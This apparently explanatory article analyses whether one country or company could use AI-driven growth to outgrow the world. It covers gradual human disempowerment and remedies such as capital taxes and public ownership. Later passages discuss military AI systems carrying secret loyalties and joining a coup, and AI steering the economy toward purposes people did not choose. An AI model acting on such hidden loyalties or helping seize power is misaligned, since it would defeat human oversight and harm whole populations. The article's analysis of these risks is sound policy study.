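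Other countries could also copy the leader's technology, which Forethought considers the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by, for example, teaching German factory workers to build robots. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block such sales, which would cost its own companies a lot of money. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

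A group that outgrew everyone else would set a worrying precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal economies outgrew the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the group together, and if the group were a single country, its government could stop a region from breaking away.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economies, one of which had a head start of 3 to 24 months. The leader's income reached 100 times its rival's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted. The gap tended to close in only about a fifth of runs.

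Sytsma drew each input at random from a wide range, so these percentages are not probabilities. Of the hundredfold gaps, 96% occurred in runs where a lead in AI technology tended to reinforce itself. This happens when one input is positive, and because that input ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, about five eighths of the draws assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start. The comparison between policies is more useful. Sytsma tested a package of tight controls on compute and hardware, imposed once the leader's income was five times its rival's. The package prevented a hundredfold gap in only 3% to 12% of cases with self-reinforcing AI progress, but in 30% to 93% of cases without it.

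Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the possibility that an authoritarian country might have an advantage in such a race. One reason could be that it can hold down consumption more easily. At Binder's rate of 0.59, an economy that reinvested 80% of its output would grow at 0.47 a year, and one that reinvested half would grow at 0.30. If they started equal, the first would be almost six times as large after ten years. To keep up, a democracy might have to accept less consumption or fewer environmental rules than its voters would like.

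Economic size does not automatically give a country control over others. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons help deter an attack. A country with 1% of world output could similarly deter an invasion, unless the leading country learned to destroy its missiles or intercept all of them. But nuclear weapons would do little to stop the leading country from growing, because a threat to start a nuclear war over new robot factories would be hard to believe. A threat of sabotage or a blockade might be more credible. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation with a large head start could succeed if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

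The leading country could make its advantage permanent by claiming most of the Solar System's energy while it was ahead. If it didn't, other countries could catch up as its growth slowed near physical limits.

A single company would find this much harder. Forethought imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and robots. If these doubled every month for nine months, they would be worth $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Forethought considers this unlikely but possible. Binder estimates that each doubling would take a year, 12 times as long. The government would also have to let a private company build an industrial base larger than its own country's.

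### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to keep them running. A shopper can buy coffee because thousands of people earn a living growing, shipping and serving it, and because the shopper has money from work. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

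Competition would drive the process even if every company followed the law and every AI system obeyed its owner. A company that has people check each decision is slower than one that lets AI decide, so it loses customers and investors. Parents and employers spend less on training people for jobs that AI will soon do, which makes people even less able to compete with AI. Voters could try to slow this down, but the companies that gain from it would have more money each year to influence voters and politicians.

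Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain comfortable, perhaps on government payments, while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy towards purposes that people did not choose and do not understand. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

The hardest claim to establish is that people would lose political control once their work was no longer needed. Millions of people already own shares through pension funds and have almost no role in running the companies, yet they receive their share of the profits because courts enforce their claims. People would lose control only if the courts and governments that uphold those claims changed too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions influence one another, so people who lost economic power would eventually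 lose political power. This is plausible, but it depends on voters failing to act for years while they still could.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and notes that they assume AI will improve without interruption as people lose influence. That assumption is doubtful if institutions stop working well, because chip factories and power grids depend on them. A breakdown would slow AI progress and might give people a chance to regain some control, though possibly in a much poorer society.

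### What the remedies would have to achieve

| Remedy | What it would have to achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive tax on capital | Stop the largest fortunes from outgrowing all others | Owners can invest in another country |
| Public ownership of capital | Give citizens an income that no government can withdraw | Whoever runs the state may control the capital |
| Rules and audits for AI systems | Make AI refuse to help with a coup, even if its developer's chief executive orders it to | The auditors may have weaker AI than the developer |
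| Several suppliers of military AI | Ensure that other systems stop any that join a coup | The systems may share the same flaws |
| Sharing AI between countries | Let others start growing before the leader is too far ahead | Dangerous abilities spread as well |
| Keeping people in important decisions | Protect human influence without losing to faster competitors | Every major competitor has to do the same |

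Faster growth would make capital easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5% a year, the investor has twice as much capital there as in the other country after about eight years. At 100%, this takes about seven months. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need international coordination. Sanctions would be a weak way to enforce it, because a tax haven that attracted enough automated factories could soon outgrow the countries sanctioning it.

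Albrecht argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers even if every country adopted it. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 50% tax means that capital must earn 10% before tax. People save less until machines are scarce enough to earn that much, and wages fall because workers have less equipment. The argument is good when returns are close to the minimum that savers accept. It is weaker during an industrial explosion, when an investor who earned 50% and paid half in tax would still have 25%. The government could also pay the revenue to workers.

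Other taxes would discourage saving less. Owners cannot move land abroad to avoid a tax, but a land tax cannot raise more than the land earns, which would probably be too little to limit inequality by itself. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but ownership of capital would still become more concentrated. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones. About half of the money people leave when they die is savings they did not live long enough to spend, so taxing it should discourage saving less.

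Public ownership could give everyone an income from automated industry without giving them control of it. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment to about half of what the usual formula would have given. Alaskans could vote against the governor, but people whose votes no longer counted would not have that option. A fund would protect citizens better if each of them held shares with voting rights that the government could not cancel.

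Drago and Laine propose developing AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, and strengthening democratic institutions. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep human labour essential for ever. The effort could still be worthwhile if it kept workers necessary for another ten years and they used their remaining bargaining power to secure lasting rights.

Using several suppliers of military AI is not always safer than using one. Suppose each supplier's systems have an independent 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. With three suppliers, the chance that at least two are compromised is under 3%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 10% to 27%. Three suppliers are therefore safer than one only if the uncompromised systems would resist a coup. These figures also assume that the risks are independent, which they would not be if all three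 suppliers trained their systems on outputs from the same model.

Forethought recommends that several independent organisations have access to the most advanced AI, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. These safeguards would have to be in place before AI could seriously help someone plot a coup, because a leader with that help could remove many of them. Forethought also advises against a single government project for advanced AI, unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because it would put the most capable systems under one chain of command. Some people want such a project to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and rival states.
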